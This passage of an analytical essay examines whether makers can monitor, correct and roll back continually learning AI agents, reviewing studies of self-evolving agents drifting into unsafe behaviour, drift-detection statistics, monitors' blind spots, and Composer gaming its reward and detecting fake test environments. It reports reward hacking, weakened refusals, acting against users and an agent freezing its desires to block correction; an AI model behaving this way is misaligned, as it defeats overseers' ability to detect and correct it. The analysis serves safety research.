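Natural selection shaped human drives in surroundings where they led to many surviving children. As Sotala argues, the drives have lasted, but the surroundings have changed, largely because of what people learned, and the same drives now lead to smaller families. Selection still influences the drives but has lost much of its influence over what they lead to, as happened to Byrnes's imaginary designer, Ev.

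In the comments on his essay, Sotala accepts this weaker version of the argument. He agrees that a drive will keep working the same way after its consequences have changed, regardless of why it arose. He rejects the stronger version, that human history gives strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to end up unrecognisably far from what its designers wanted. He thinks an AI trained consistently for one aim should stay closer to it than people stayed to fitness, because people were never selected for a single aim.

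This reassures designers only about things they reward directly. People still care for their children, and selection favoured the caring itself. Designers add a curiosity reward, by contrast, for what it leads to. Years later, a household robot may still be rewarded for surprises exactly as designed, though by then the surprises might come mostly from the neighbours. Even on Sotala's optimistic reading, the robot's appetite for novelty lasts, but its usefulness depends on where the robot lives and what it has already learned.

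### Why human progress sped up

The surroundings changed quickly because people began to accumulate knowledge. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a version of his essay on evolution, Pope estimates how much learning was going to waste before then. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes

2 × 20 × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

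for every one that natural selection makes. In most animals, nearly all of this learning disappears at death. Once humans could teach their children, some of it survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, Pope calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

That figure is vastly larger than the ratios of 1.5 and 5.7 that Perreault measured. But Pope counts learning steps, while Perreault measured how much objects changed, and most of what a brain learns in a day doesn't change the objects people make, such as arrowheads.

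Pope concludes that human progress took off because culture removed one bottleneck. Brains had long been improving smoothly, with no sudden jump in how well each one learned. He expects nothing as dramatic in AI, where developers don't spread their computing power across millions of short-lived learners.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, calls this history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Long before human culture, animals passed on what they learned through teaching, imitation and other means. Beavers leave their dams to the next generation. Monkeys seem well equipped to imitate, since about 10% of the neurons in certain brain regions respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Kulveit asks why, if passing on more knowledge was so valuable, animals had not already evolved to gain much more of the benefit.

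Kulveit offers another explanation, in which culture began a second evolutionary search when ideas started to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. This search led to fire, symbolic language and trade. To show how abruptly that could happen, he imagines a world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits gives a human ancestor a 50% fitness advantage. The ancestors might have had ample capacity to pass the string on without having found it. Cannell replies that without symbolic language, none of the older channels could carry much general knowledge. Kulveit considers symbolic language exactly the kind of single discovery that could cause a jump.

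Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the human takeoff, and Kulveit denies that anyone understands it well enough. He also doubts Pope's claim that the same cause is absent in AI. In his example, GPT-4 loses what it learned in one chat when a user opens another, much as most animals' learning dies with them. Learning that lasts after release would remove that limit. The resulting jump could be smaller than the human one, as Pope expects, but an agent that stores skills and shares them with other copies has the feature that Pope holds responsible for human progress.

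### Optimization slack

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* tries to restate the dispute without relying on the details of evolution. It defines "optimization slack" as the room an inner learner has to manoeuvre before the outer process corrects it. This slack can come from a gap in time, information or causation, and in human evolution all three gaps were enormous. Selection acted only once a generation. Whether a person reproduced provided at most one bit of information, compared with more than a billion updates in the brain. Selection could also act only on genes, which affect what an adult believes or wants through a long and indirect chain of causes.

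On this reading, the number of generations matters less than how closely the learner is supervised. Even a system that made few updates could have a lot of slack if nobody could tell what the updates meant. The condition v · T < m, which compares drift with the designers' response time, covers only delay. A company might respond to its robot within an hour and still correct the wrong thing because it knew only that the customer was annoyed.

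Nobody has measured slack in an AI system. The essay suggests counting the computations an agent makes between rewarded actions, or estimating how far a training signal lies from the parts of the network it is supposed to change. It also proposes training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then testing which keeps its intended behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

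A commenter on the essay doubts that any measurement would settle the argument. Pope's side would concede if AI training turned out to have a lot of slack, but doesn't believe it does. Yudkowsky and Soares would not be reassured by finding only a little slack, because they also doubt that people can and will use their chances to correct an agent. For example, a company that receives an alarm every minute but keeps its robots running for commercial reasons has little slack in the technical sense, yet not much control.

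### A fast learner inside a slow one

AI researchers already have experience with fast inner loops. In meta-learning, a system practises many tasks in order to get better at learning new ones. Model-agnostic meta-learning, the method with a costly inner loop that Pope cites, works like this:

1. Begin with a set of weights, θ.
2. For each practice task i, make a copy of θ and train it on that task for k steps. The result is θᵢ.
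3. Score θᵢ on new examples from the same task. Its loss, Lᵢ, is lower when it does better.
4. Adjust θ so that future copies will score better, discard the old copies and begin again:

θ ← θ − γ · ∇_θ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ)

Here γ sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇_θ gives the direction in which the total loss rises fastest.

Suppose the household robot's makers train a copy of it in each of 100 simulated homes, with ten steps of learning per copy. Together the copies take 1,000 steps for every step of the outer loop, but the outer loop still steers them because it sets each copy's starting weights. If no single step moves the weights by more than a distance s, every copy finishes within 10s of where it started. The outer loop then uses each copy's score to evaluate the starting point.

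Now the makers release one copy, which keeps learning at ten updates a second. After a day it has taken 864,000 steps, so the limit has grown from 10s to 864,000s. The copy may move much less than that, since many of its steps will cancel out. But the guarantee that held in training is no longer useful, and there are no further scores to correct the starting point. The design by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik would have the same limitation, because customers would use the agent only after scoring had ended.

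Learning can be faster than natural selection and still remain under its control. Every animal that learns does so faster than its species evolves, yet Kulveit remarks that evolution kept brains mostly aligned with evolutionary goals in every species except ours. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, as arguing that human culture arose because it can produce adaptations to changing environments faster than genes can. If faster learning always escaped selection's control, we would expect to see this in many more species, and faster learning would have been unlikely to evolve in the first place.

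As with other animals, each human life ended, selection scored it by its surviving descendants, and a child started again from a genome. But languages, tools, farms and cities passed from one generation to the next, and no process regularly scored a whole culture and returned it to an earlier state. Cultural learning continued after individuals died, and it was the inner loop that selection no longer controlled.

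An AI agent can carry learning past a restart in the same way. A robot's makers might restore its original weights every night but leave its notes, its saved skills and the garage it has rebuilt. The next morning, the original network would start work in surroundings its makers never tested, with instructions an earlier version wrote.

Two-level training doesn't prove that designers can steer any fast learner. Its outer loop improves θ only for the kinds of task that researchers include, and it needs a score that reflects what they want. Those conditions are much easier to meet in closed practice tasks than in a customer's home. The comparison does show that fast learning alone doesn't end designers' control. A robot that learns by itself after release may learn no faster than its copies did in training, but its makers may still lose control of it if they can't see what it is learning, can't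 score the results, and can't return both the robot and what it has built up to a state they trust.

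## Whether monitoring can keep up with an agent that keeps changing

Natural selection acted on how many children people had, not directly on what they learned in the meantime. A company can monitor what its agents learn by reading their notes every day, testing them after each update and comparing a thousand copies with one another. Pope's third condition for a repeat of the human case was an inner learner that runs with no supervision, and agents watched this closely would not meet that condition.

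This reply works only if the company recognises harmful drift before it has gone too far. Researchers have started to measure drift in test environments, but not in agents driven mainly by curiosity. Nearly all the self-evolving agents they tested learn from success or failure at tasks. The partial exception is Absolute Zero, where the model earns a reward for proposing exercises it can learn from. The measurements therefore show how continued learning can change an agent's behaviour, but not how much a curiosity reward would add to that change.

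### Four routes of drift

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful drift in four parts of an agent: its weights, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to handle a task).

To study changes to a model's weights, the researchers tested models from Absolute Zero and two other self-training projects. Every model that had trained on exercises it generated itself became less safe, even when the exercises contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers then repeated Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Safety declined gradually throughout the training. They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. After it trained itself, it carried out the kind of harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

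Drift through memory could be sudden. In one simulation, a customer-service agent with fixed weights kept records of 100 rounds of work, and the team gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. In another case, a coding agent practised repairing software for three rounds, which produced a set of strategies distilled from its own work. When given those strategies, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

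The team also gave seven leading models invented records of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models then acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the records. Because the researchers wrote the records, this figure shows how strongly a misleading history can affect a model, not how often real work would produce such a history.

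Shao and colleagues tested tool-making with 25 pairs of jobs. The first job was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second was similar but carried a security risk, such as an archive designed to write files where it shouldn't. Across eight models, the second job went wrong in 65.5% of cases, with a range from 56% to 76%. In nearly half of these failures, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, so a reviewer who inspected the tool when the agent made it would have found nothing wrong.

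The workflow test gave reviewers even less evidence to work with. A search program spent 20 rounds improving how a model wrote code. The best workflow, in which the model wrote three answers and then chose among them, looked harmless, but the refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The choosing step could favour a more detailed answer, and in the team's example the more detailed answer to a harmful request was also more dangerous.

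A company would need a different kind of monitoring for each route. Occasional tests could track the slow decline in the self-trained weights, but they might miss the refund agent's change for weeks. Only a test of the whole system would have revealed the problem in the workflow.

### Ordinary learning that causes later harm

Comparing an agent before and after learning can't show which failures the learning caused, because an agent may also fail by chance. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by pairing each learning agent with a twin that doesn't learn.

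Their agents work as personal assistants to a fictional user, with 89 linked files such as emails, calendars, health records and finances. An agent first does five ordinary tasks and receives feedback on whether it completed them. In response, it may rewrite one part of itself (its operating instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills), but its weights stay fixed. The researchers then switch learning off and set five more tasks in which a habit from the first five could do harm. Nobody attacks the agent, and every later task has a safe solution. The 48 task sequences cover four kinds of work and four kinds of harm.

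One agent, for example, changed a tool that hid private details by default so that it hid them only on request. Another agent adopted a useful instruction after feedback on an early task, and later followed it when giving somebody access details they didn't need, which its twin withheld. In the same way, a household robot praised by its owner for thorough answers could give away the neighbours' door code.

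The learning agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their non-learning twins. But in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), the learning agents behaved unsafely in ways that the researchers' automated judge attributed to their learning. The twins never behaved unsafely, largely because of how the researchers chose the tests. They started with tasks that a non-learning agent handled safely, then had a program reword them up to five times to look for versions that only the learning agent would handle unsafely. Das and colleagues compare this to deliberate stress-testing and say that the cases may not be representative.

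A fairer comparison uses all 3,435 task versions the search produced. The learning agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only the twin failed in 242. Ordinary learning therefore raised the number of failures by about a third, even with a search that targeted exactly this kind of failure, and it may have made the agent safer in some cases.

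The team also built an automated monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the agent responds. A classifier picks out suspicious patterns, and a language model then judges whether the risk is still live. In a test on one model, Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst on the part of the agent where failures were most common:

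| What the agent could rewrite | Unsafe in the selected tests (three models) | Harmful outputs the monitor caught (Kimi K2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating instructions | 38.8% | 90.0% |
| Memory procedures | 37.1% | 88.9% |
| Tools and skills | 55.8% | 54.8% |

Das and colleagues explain that once a tool contains a fault, the agent's reasoning about using it can be innocent. The monitor also needs the full reasoning, which some developers don't release. Grok 4.3's reasoning is encrypted, and GPT 5.6 Luna provides only short summaries.

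In ordinary use, most of the monitor's alarms would be false. About 41% of the outputs in the test were harmful. If the share in ordinary use were 1% and the monitor made errors at the same rates, then among 10,000 outputs it would catch 71 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 960 of the safe ones. Only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

### How far present agents keep learning

The argument that designers will lose control assumes that an agent keeps building on what it has learned. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that agents using current methods do this only weakly. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash streams of 100 to 200 tasks, and changed the kind of task every 50 tasks. The tasks involved querying databases, calling software functions to fulfill requests and running science experiments in a text-based world. The model's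 weights stayed fixed, and its only feedback was whether it had succeeded.

The study compared three learning methods. ReasoningBank stores lessons from past tasks and retrieves the one that best matches a new request. GEPA rewrites a section of the agent's standing instructions. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, memory, skills and controlling code. The agent started with an average success rate of 62%. By the end of the streams, GEPA had raised it by 3.7 percentage points, ReasoningBank by 2.5 and Meta-Harness by 1.4.

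The agents learned more than this along the way, but lost much of it. GEPA gained 6.2 points on the tasks it was currently practising, but its performance on other tasks suffered. In one stream, when a new kind of task arrived, it condensed seven sections of database advice into a single section less than a third as long. By the end, its 4-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared.

An agent that overwrites its old lessons can't easily build one discovery on another the way the robot with the drill did. For now, this weakness gives monitors some time, but better learning methods would remove that protection. Forgetting also doesn't make the agents predictable, because a forgotten lesson may be one that kept the agent safe. The streams were too short to show what an agent would accumulate over months.

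### Checking every update

A company could also check each change before the agent starts to use it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers. They observe that harmless information can become dangerous when an agent stores it and gives it a larger role. For example, an agent might record that one customer was pleased with a refund and turn that into a policy of offering refunds, which the fact alone doesn't justify.

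Their proposal separates steps that a self-evolving agent usually runs together:

1. The agent finishes a task, receives feedback and proposes some changes to itself.
2. A gate removes any change that lacks a known source, reaches further than its evidence allows, grants the agent new powers without permission, or can't be reversed.
3. The system ranks only the remaining changes by how useful they seem, and adopts one or none.
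4. When the agent is about to act on a stored change, a second check asks whether the change should influence this particular decision.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because a very useful change could otherwise make up for a missing permission. Step 4 is needed because permission to keep something differs from permission to act on it. For example, a robot may need to remember a door code to water the neighbours' plants, but it should not read the code out to a visitor.

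Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest that the gate run the old and new versions of the agent on a fixed set of test situations. If the new version does its job equally well but skips a confirmation or refuses less often, somebody should narrow, isolate or review the change. The system would repeat the tests after later updates and compare the results with a recorded baseline, since a series of acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one.

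The survey describes encouraging results for some parts of this scheme. In AuthMem-Bench, a test of how agents handle the authority behind their memories, researchers labelled each stored memory with how much authority its source had, and checked the label before the agent acted. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs of cases, and success at authorised tasks hardly changed. But few studies have followed an agent after it resumed learning, and the survey presents the full scheme as a requirement that nobody has yet shown to work from end to end.

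The test of continual learners gives some idea of how much learning a gate prevents. Meta-Harness accepts an edit only if it improves results on the current kind of task, and in two of the streams this rule rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Performance on other tasks dropped by only 0.3 and 0.5 points in those streams. When Chen, Huang and colleagues removed the rule, the drops grew to 3.1 and 5.5 points. The gate kept the agent stable largely by stopping it from learning. It also checked only the current kind of task, so in another stream it let through an edit that wiped out a useful earlier habit. Tests that included older tasks would probably have caught this.

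An agent may pass every fixed test and still have an unsafe rule that it doesn't use until a suitable task comes up. The standard for judging changes can also shift if the system that scores them is itself learning.

How often a company can run such checks depends on whether the agent stores what it learns in notes or in its weights. If an agent saves 20 notes a day, the company could run 200 tests after each one, or 4,000 tests a day. The household robot that updates its weights ten times a second makes 36,000 updates an hour. Its makers could run the 200 tests hourly, but each round would cover 36,000 updates, and they couldn't read the updates to find which one caused a problem.

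### How long drift takes to detect

When a company can't inspect the updates themselves, it has to infer drift from what the agent does. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart devised control charts to show factories when a process had started turning out bad parts. E. S. Page built on that work in 1954 with a method that is now standard. It keeps a running score, S, and updates it after each checked action x:

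S_new = max(0, S_old + ln[p₁(x) / p₀(x)])

Here p₀(x) is the probability that an agent behaving normally takes that action, and p₁(x) is the probability that a drifted agent takes it. Normal actions tend to push the score down towards zero. After a drift, the score tends to climb, and the method raises an alarm when it reaches ln(A). The designer chooses A, which is roughly the average number of checks between false alarms.

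How fast the score climbs depends on how different the new behaviour is. Its average rise per check is

D = Σ p₁(x) · ln[p₁(x) / p₀(x)]

where the sum covers all possible actions. The average delay before an alarm is therefore about

delay ≈ ln(A) / D checked actions

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no other method can do much better in the worst case.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 copies of a robot each act once a minute, and the makers check 1% of the actions, or ten a minute. They set A at 1,000,000, which gives them a false alarm about every ten weeks. ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8. If 1% of the robots' actions are normally harmful, the formula gives the following delays:

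| Share of harmful actions after the drift | D | Checks before an alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2.7% | 0.01 | 1,380 | 2.3 hours |
| About 1.14% | 0.0001 | 138,000 | 9.6 days |

If the robots update once an hour, they will go through about 230 updates in those 9.6 days. The smaller drift also does more damage before anyone notices, adding about 19,000 harmful actions across all the copies in 9.6 days, compared with roughly 2,300 in 2.3 hours for the larger drift.

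The example assumes that all the copies drift in the same way, so the makers can pool their checks. If one robot drifts by itself in a customer's home, the makers can use only their checks of that robot, which cover one action every 100 minutes. Detecting the larger drift would then take about 96 days, and detecting the smaller one would take 26 years.

Checking a sample of actions is also a poor way to catch harm that happens once. If a robot gives away a door code a single time, there is a 99% chance that nobody checks that action.

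### When the agent is meant to change

Page's method was designed for a machine that should keep behaving the same way. An agent that keeps learning is supposed to change, so its designers have no fixed baseline p₀ to compare it with.

Designers could use the robot's behaviour at release as the baseline, but a robot that has since learned to fold towels would then set off an alarm by folding them. They could instead update the baseline as the robot learns, but slow drift would then pass unnoticed. Suppose the share of harmful actions starts at 1% and grows by a hundredth of its current value with each hourly update. After 230 updates it will be nearly 10%. At ten checks a minute, detecting a single step, such as the one from 1% to 1.01%, would take more than five years, and the baseline would move again after an hour.

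A better approach is to keep the baseline fixed for things that should never change, such as the share of conversations in which the robot reveals private information, and let everything else vary. This only works if the makers know in advance what those things are and can recognise them in new situations. They may have listed the rooms the robot must not enter without thinking of the signals in the walls that it has since learned to read.

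A change in even a simple habit can be hard to judge. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained agents on requests with details missing, where the right response was to ask the user. With Meta-Harness, the agent learned to ask in 60.8% of these cases. The next tasks supplied all the details and penalised unnecessary questions, so the agent rewrote its instructions to act at once. This was correct for the new tasks, but when the researchers went back to requests with missing details, the agent asked in only 8.5% of cases.

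A monitor that counted the agent's questions during the second set of tasks would have recorded a sharp fall, and because the agent succeeded at those tasks, the fall would have looked like an improvement. Only a test with missing details could show that the agent had stopped asking when it needed to. A household robot that changed in the same way might stop asking permission before taking something apart.

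Curiosity makes a changing agent even harder to monitor. Many monitors flag unusual behaviour, on the assumption that trouble looks different from routine. A curiosity reward based on novelty or prediction error encourages the agent to seek out the unusual, so such a monitor would keep flagging the agent for doing what its designers rewarded. The designers could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the harmful discoveries too.

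### Faster monitors

The delays above assume that 1% of actions are checked, which is realistic for human reviewers, but automated monitors can check far more. If the makers of the 1,000 robots checked every action, the delay for the smaller drift would fall from 9.6 days to 2.3 hours. With this method, the delay grows only with the logarithm of A, so making false alarms a thousand times rarer would lengthen the delay by just half.

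The monitor doesn't have to be very accurate either. Suppose it catches 71% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 9.7% of safe ones, the rates Das and colleagues measured. These errors make drifted behaviour harder to tell from normal behaviour, reducing D from 0.01 to about 0.0006 when harmful actions rise from 1% to 2.7%. A monitor that checked 1% of actions would then need about 41 hours to raise the alarm, compared with 2.3 hours for a perfect one. But if the same monitor checked every action, it would need about 24 minutes. The increase in flagged actions would reveal the drift, even though most of those actions would be safe.

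Automated monitors can also read an agent's notes and instructions as soon as it writes them. A rule to offer refunds is visible in the text before the agent has given away any money. If agents learn by writing such text, a company may not have to wait for a pattern to appear in their behaviour. Its monitors can also improve along with the agents, since both can use the same advances in language models.

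This holds only if the monitor's errors are random. If it always misses a certain kind of harm, its results look the same before and after the drift, so D is zero and checking more actions doesn't help. The monitor in SEABench missed nearly half of the harmful outputs that came from rewritten tools. These misses seem systematic, because the reasoning the monitor read gave no sign of the fault. Monitors that inspect tools and results directly could catch such faults. But a monitor trained on known failures has no examples of a new kind that an agent discovers, and after an alarm the company still has to find out what changed and undo it.

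## Whether periodic retraining and limits on updates can restore control

After a monitor raises an alarm, the agent's makers must correct it, which they can do by retraining it or restoring an earlier checkpoint. They can also prevent some problems by limiting in advance what the agent may change about itself and by testing each change before it takes effect. In each case, people keep the outer loop running after release, as Pope expects. The evidence comes mostly from language models that learn from task rewards and from the regulation of products with much narrower jobs than a curious agent would have.

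### A correction loop that runs every five hours

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is the clearest case of a model that its makers keep retraining after release. Cursor produces a new checkpoint about every five hours and runs tests before each release, including one called CursorBench.

Jackson and colleagues keep the cycle short because reinforcement learning works best with data from the same version of the model that is being trained. Data from an older version make training harder and are more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. Even fresh data from users are noisy, so the team needs large batches to make any progress.

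Composer gamed its reward in two ways, which needed different fixes. The team fixed the problem of broken commands by counting them as failures instead of discarding them. The habit of asking questions was harder to fix, because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. But the reward never penalized further questions, however many Composer asked, so without a change it would have edited less and less. The team adjusted the reward until the rate of editing stabilized.

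Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain, whereas a simulation simply gives the model a higher score. The team therefore treats each exploit as a bug report. The argument is fair for faults that users notice and mind, but less reassuring about the questions, which the team discovered by monitoring Composer's behaviour. The team also accepts that learning from live use gives the model more to exploit, since every step that turns a user's behaviour into a reward can contain a mistake.

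Composer shows that people can run an outer loop in hours when one central model serves everybody and most users react within an hour. But it is a coding product with no curiosity reward, and Cursor chooses what it learns from. Cursor expects feedback to arrive less often as its agents take on longer tasks, although users will then be judging a finished piece of work each time. A household robot might loosen a pipe months before anyone sees the leak, and faster training would not shorten that delay. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations. At about five checkpoints a day, 1,000 such versions would need nearly 5,000 rounds of tests daily.

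Tests before release may also miss some behaviour. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes detect whether it is in a fake environment, and then tries tricks to earn more reward there. He was describing training, but a model could also behave differently in a simulated test. Its makers would then learn more by watching it in real use, but they would have to release it first.

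### When testing takes longer than updating

Cursor's tests fit into a five-hour cycle. A full safety evaluation would take longer, because people have to try to provoke harmful behaviour in many kinds of situation and then study the results. Suppose it takes two weeks, a figure chosen for illustration. The number of updates in that time is

(14 × 24) / 5 ≈ 67

The evaluators would be judging a model that the company had already replaced 67 times. More evaluators would let the company examine more versions, but each result would still arrive two weeks late. To evaluate the model in use, the company would have to shorten the evaluation or delay updates.

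| Arrangement | Updates released per year | Distance between the running version and the newest one with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once, with one evaluation at a time | 1,752 | 67 to 134 updates |
| Release at once, with a separate evaluation of every update | 1,752 | about 67 updates |
| Evaluate each update before releasing it | 26 | none |
| Release 50 updates, then stop until the latest passes | about 750 | up to 50 updates |

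The company might instead keep training privately and release only versions that have passed testing. Its users would always have a tested model, but the data they generate would come from a version 67 updates behind the one in training. Cursor's short cycle is meant to avoid such stale data, so the company would have to change its training method as well as its release schedule.

The last arrangement in the table is a compromise, and it works better if the company limits the total change rather than the number of updates. The household robot, updating its weights ten times a second, would make about 12 million updates in two weeks, most of them trivial. Developers of language models often discourage large changes with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference version. A company could stop updates once the divergence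 reached a limit.

KL divergence is the same quantity as D, which determines how soon a monitor notices drift. Even a limit of 0.01 would allow harmful actions to rise from 1% to about 2.7% if all the change went in that direction. The company would also have to measure the divergence in the right situations, because a robot could behave almost exactly as before in the kitchen but very differently in a garage that nobody included in the measurement.

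### What rollback leaves behind

Rollback is quick and doesn't require anyone to understand the fault. But the makers need to know which checkpoint came before the fault, and that depends on how often they test. If they run one evaluation at a time, they might learn that version 67 was unsafe when version 134 was already running. The last version to pass would be version 0, so they would lose four weeks of learning. If they had evaluated every update, they could return to the last one that passed and lose about two weeks.

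The makers could recover the useful learning they lost by rolling back if they retrained the old checkpoint on records from the lost weeks, but they would first have to find and remove whatever had taught Composer to issue broken commands. They would also need to correct the reward, because with the same reward the older Composer would have had the same incentive and would probably have learned to do it again.

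Curiosity makes rollbacks less effective. When a rollback erases what an agent learned from a discovery, the discovery is new to the agent again, and so the agent is rewarded again for making it. A robot restored to its state before it first entered a garage will get the same curiosity reward for exploring the garage as it did the first time. Unless its makers also lock the door or change the reward, the robot may repeat the same behavior.

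Makers can also start again from a model that never had the agent's experiences. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built Composer 2 by training an open model, Kimi K2.5, on code-rich data and then applying large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor wanted a better coding model, but the same approach would remove any drift in an agent's old weights. The new model would lack any useful learning that the makers didn't manage to teach it again.

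None of these methods reverses what an agent has already done, such as sending a payment or giving away a door code, or removes what it has passed on to other systems. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) took skills that one language model had built up and gave them to other models of three different sizes, without further training. The smallest model gained little, but one with 4 billion weights became better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material and at handling harmful requests. These were safety skills, but a harmful skill could presumably spread in the same way, and rolling back the first model would not remove the copies.

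Other systems may also depend on the newer version. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a regulation think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to decide how sensitive the ward's alarms should be. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its makers tested it on, and it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. If the hospital then adjusted the alarms to suit the new scores, rolling back the first system would disrupt them again.

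### Freezing desires while knowledge grows

Makers would need fewer rollbacks if an agent could go on learning facts without any change in what it wants. Byrnes examines this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He has in mind a future agent, built somewhat like a brain, with two separate learning processes. One updates its knowledge. When it hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, it knows something new but wants the same things as before. The other updates its desires, so that if it tries an activity and finds it rewarding, it will want to do it again. In simplified form, the second process is

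V_new = V_old + α · (R − V_old)

V is how good the agent expects something to be, R is how rewarding it turns out to be, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the robot values a visit to the neighbours' flat at 2, and the visit is surprising enough to bring a reward of 10. With α = 0.1, the value rises to 2.8, and similar visits would bring it closer to 10. With α = 0, the value stays at 2, though the robot still learns the layout of the flat.

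Byrnes argues for stopping the second process because it eventually fits the agent's desires too closely to the reward, including the reward's mistakes. The agent then learns to game the reward, as he expects with rewards based on users' satisfaction. He doesn't think designers can switch off the first process, because an agent has to keep learning about the world to achieve anything important. Switching off the second might make the agent less capable, but planning could replace much of what habits do.

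The simplest limit stops updates after a fixed time by setting the learning rate, α, to zero. Statisticians use this method, called early stopping, when they expect a learner to pick up the true pattern before the errors in the data. Byrnes doubts that desires develop in that order. "Don't get caught misleading people" is no more complicated than "don't mislead people", and he expects an agent to learn it first because people get annoyed when they catch the agent misleading them. If he is right, stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

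He is more hopeful about stopping updates selectively. He thinks human compassion may work this way. People learn it from others who are physically present, and the learning pauses when nobody is there, so someone who gets away with harming a distant stranger doesn't gradually stop caring about strangers. Designers might similarly give an agent one strong desire and prevent any other from becoming comparably strong.

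An agent's desire can stay fixed while the concepts it depends on change, as with the robot that had to decide whether the signals in the walls were private. Byrnes calls this problem concept extrapolation and regards it as the main danger of stopping updates too soon. He thinks people underestimate it because, when judging whether something counts as "human flourishing", they consult their own sense of what is good, which the agent would lack even though it had the concept.

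One commenter on the essay doubts that an agent would lack it. The commenter points out that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions picked up from human writing and later training. Byrnes's answer to such examples is that the internet is full of stories about strange futures, so the questions are less unfamiliar to a language model than they seem. He also admits that his expectation of blatant failures, rather than gradual or partial ones, is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

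Freezing a curious agent's desires would stop new discoveries from giving it new appetites. But the agent would keep any appetite for novelty it had already acquired, and its makers would lose one way of changing that appetite. While α is zero, neither lowering β nor improving the task reward changes what the agent wants. To correct the agent's desires, its makers would have to unfreeze them for a time, and any surprise during that period could influence the result.

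Byrnes adds that an agent with enough foresight might freeze its own desires, either by avoiding situations that would change them or by editing its own learning rate. This would help its designers if its desires were the ones they intended, but otherwise it would block their corrections. Nobody has yet built the kind of agent Byrnes describes. Today's language models have no known switch that stops their desires from changing while their knowledge keeps growing.

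### Accepting or rejecting one change at a time

Developers can already limit which parts of an agent change. The survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues recommended that a gate check each change before the agent uses it, and SafeEvolve is a working system along those lines. The agent is a language model together with instructions and a library of short written skills. Its tools stay fixed. Mao and colleagues improve the instructions and skills as follows:

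1. The agent works through a set of tasks, and the system sorts its failures by type.
2. A stronger language model proposes a change to a single component, either the safety instructions or the skills, and leaves everything else as it was.
3. The system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks.
4. It accepts the change if J(new) ≥ J(old) + δ, where J is the average score and δ is the smallest improvement worth having. It rejects any change that makes the agent less safe, less useful or less reliable at carrying out tasks.
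5. It stores each accepted change as a new version, with the evidence for it and the information needed to undo it.

The system then trains the model's weights while the model uses the improved skills. The accept-or-reject test doesn't apply to this stage, though a KL penalty discourages the weights from moving too far. For Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the researchers measured the effect of each part:

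| What changed | Compliance with harmful requests (score) | Harmful requests refused | Performance on harmless requests (score) | Attacks by hidden instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5 | 29.0% | 83.1 | 2.4% |
| Weights only | 63.8 | 25.1% | 85.3 | 1.8% |
| Skills only | 16.8 | 77.0% | 77.5 | 0.9% |
| Skills and weights | 12.3 | 83.8% | 71.3 | 0.8% |

About 90% of the fall in harmful compliance came from skills that a person could read and delete, with the weights unchanged. Training the weights without the skills increased harmful compliance. This is a good reason for designers who want to keep control to put new learning in the skills first and change the weights less often.

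Making this model safer lowered its score on harmless requests by almost 12 points. A second model of about the same size improved on harmless requests, from 43.6 to 63.4, so the loss isn't inevitable. Some accepted changes also made the agent stop safely before it had finished its task.

SafeEvolve ran in simulated environments where a program could check whether the agent had succeeded and whether an attack had worked. It was designed to make agents safer, so it shows that a gated process can improve safety, but not that a gate would contain an agent learning for some other reason. Requiring a higher score for each change would also suit a curious agent poorly, because much of what it learns has no immediate use and would be rejected. Designers could instead accept any change that does no measurable harm, but the agent would then accumulate knowledge whose effects their tests had not revealed.

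### Rules that fix the limits in advance

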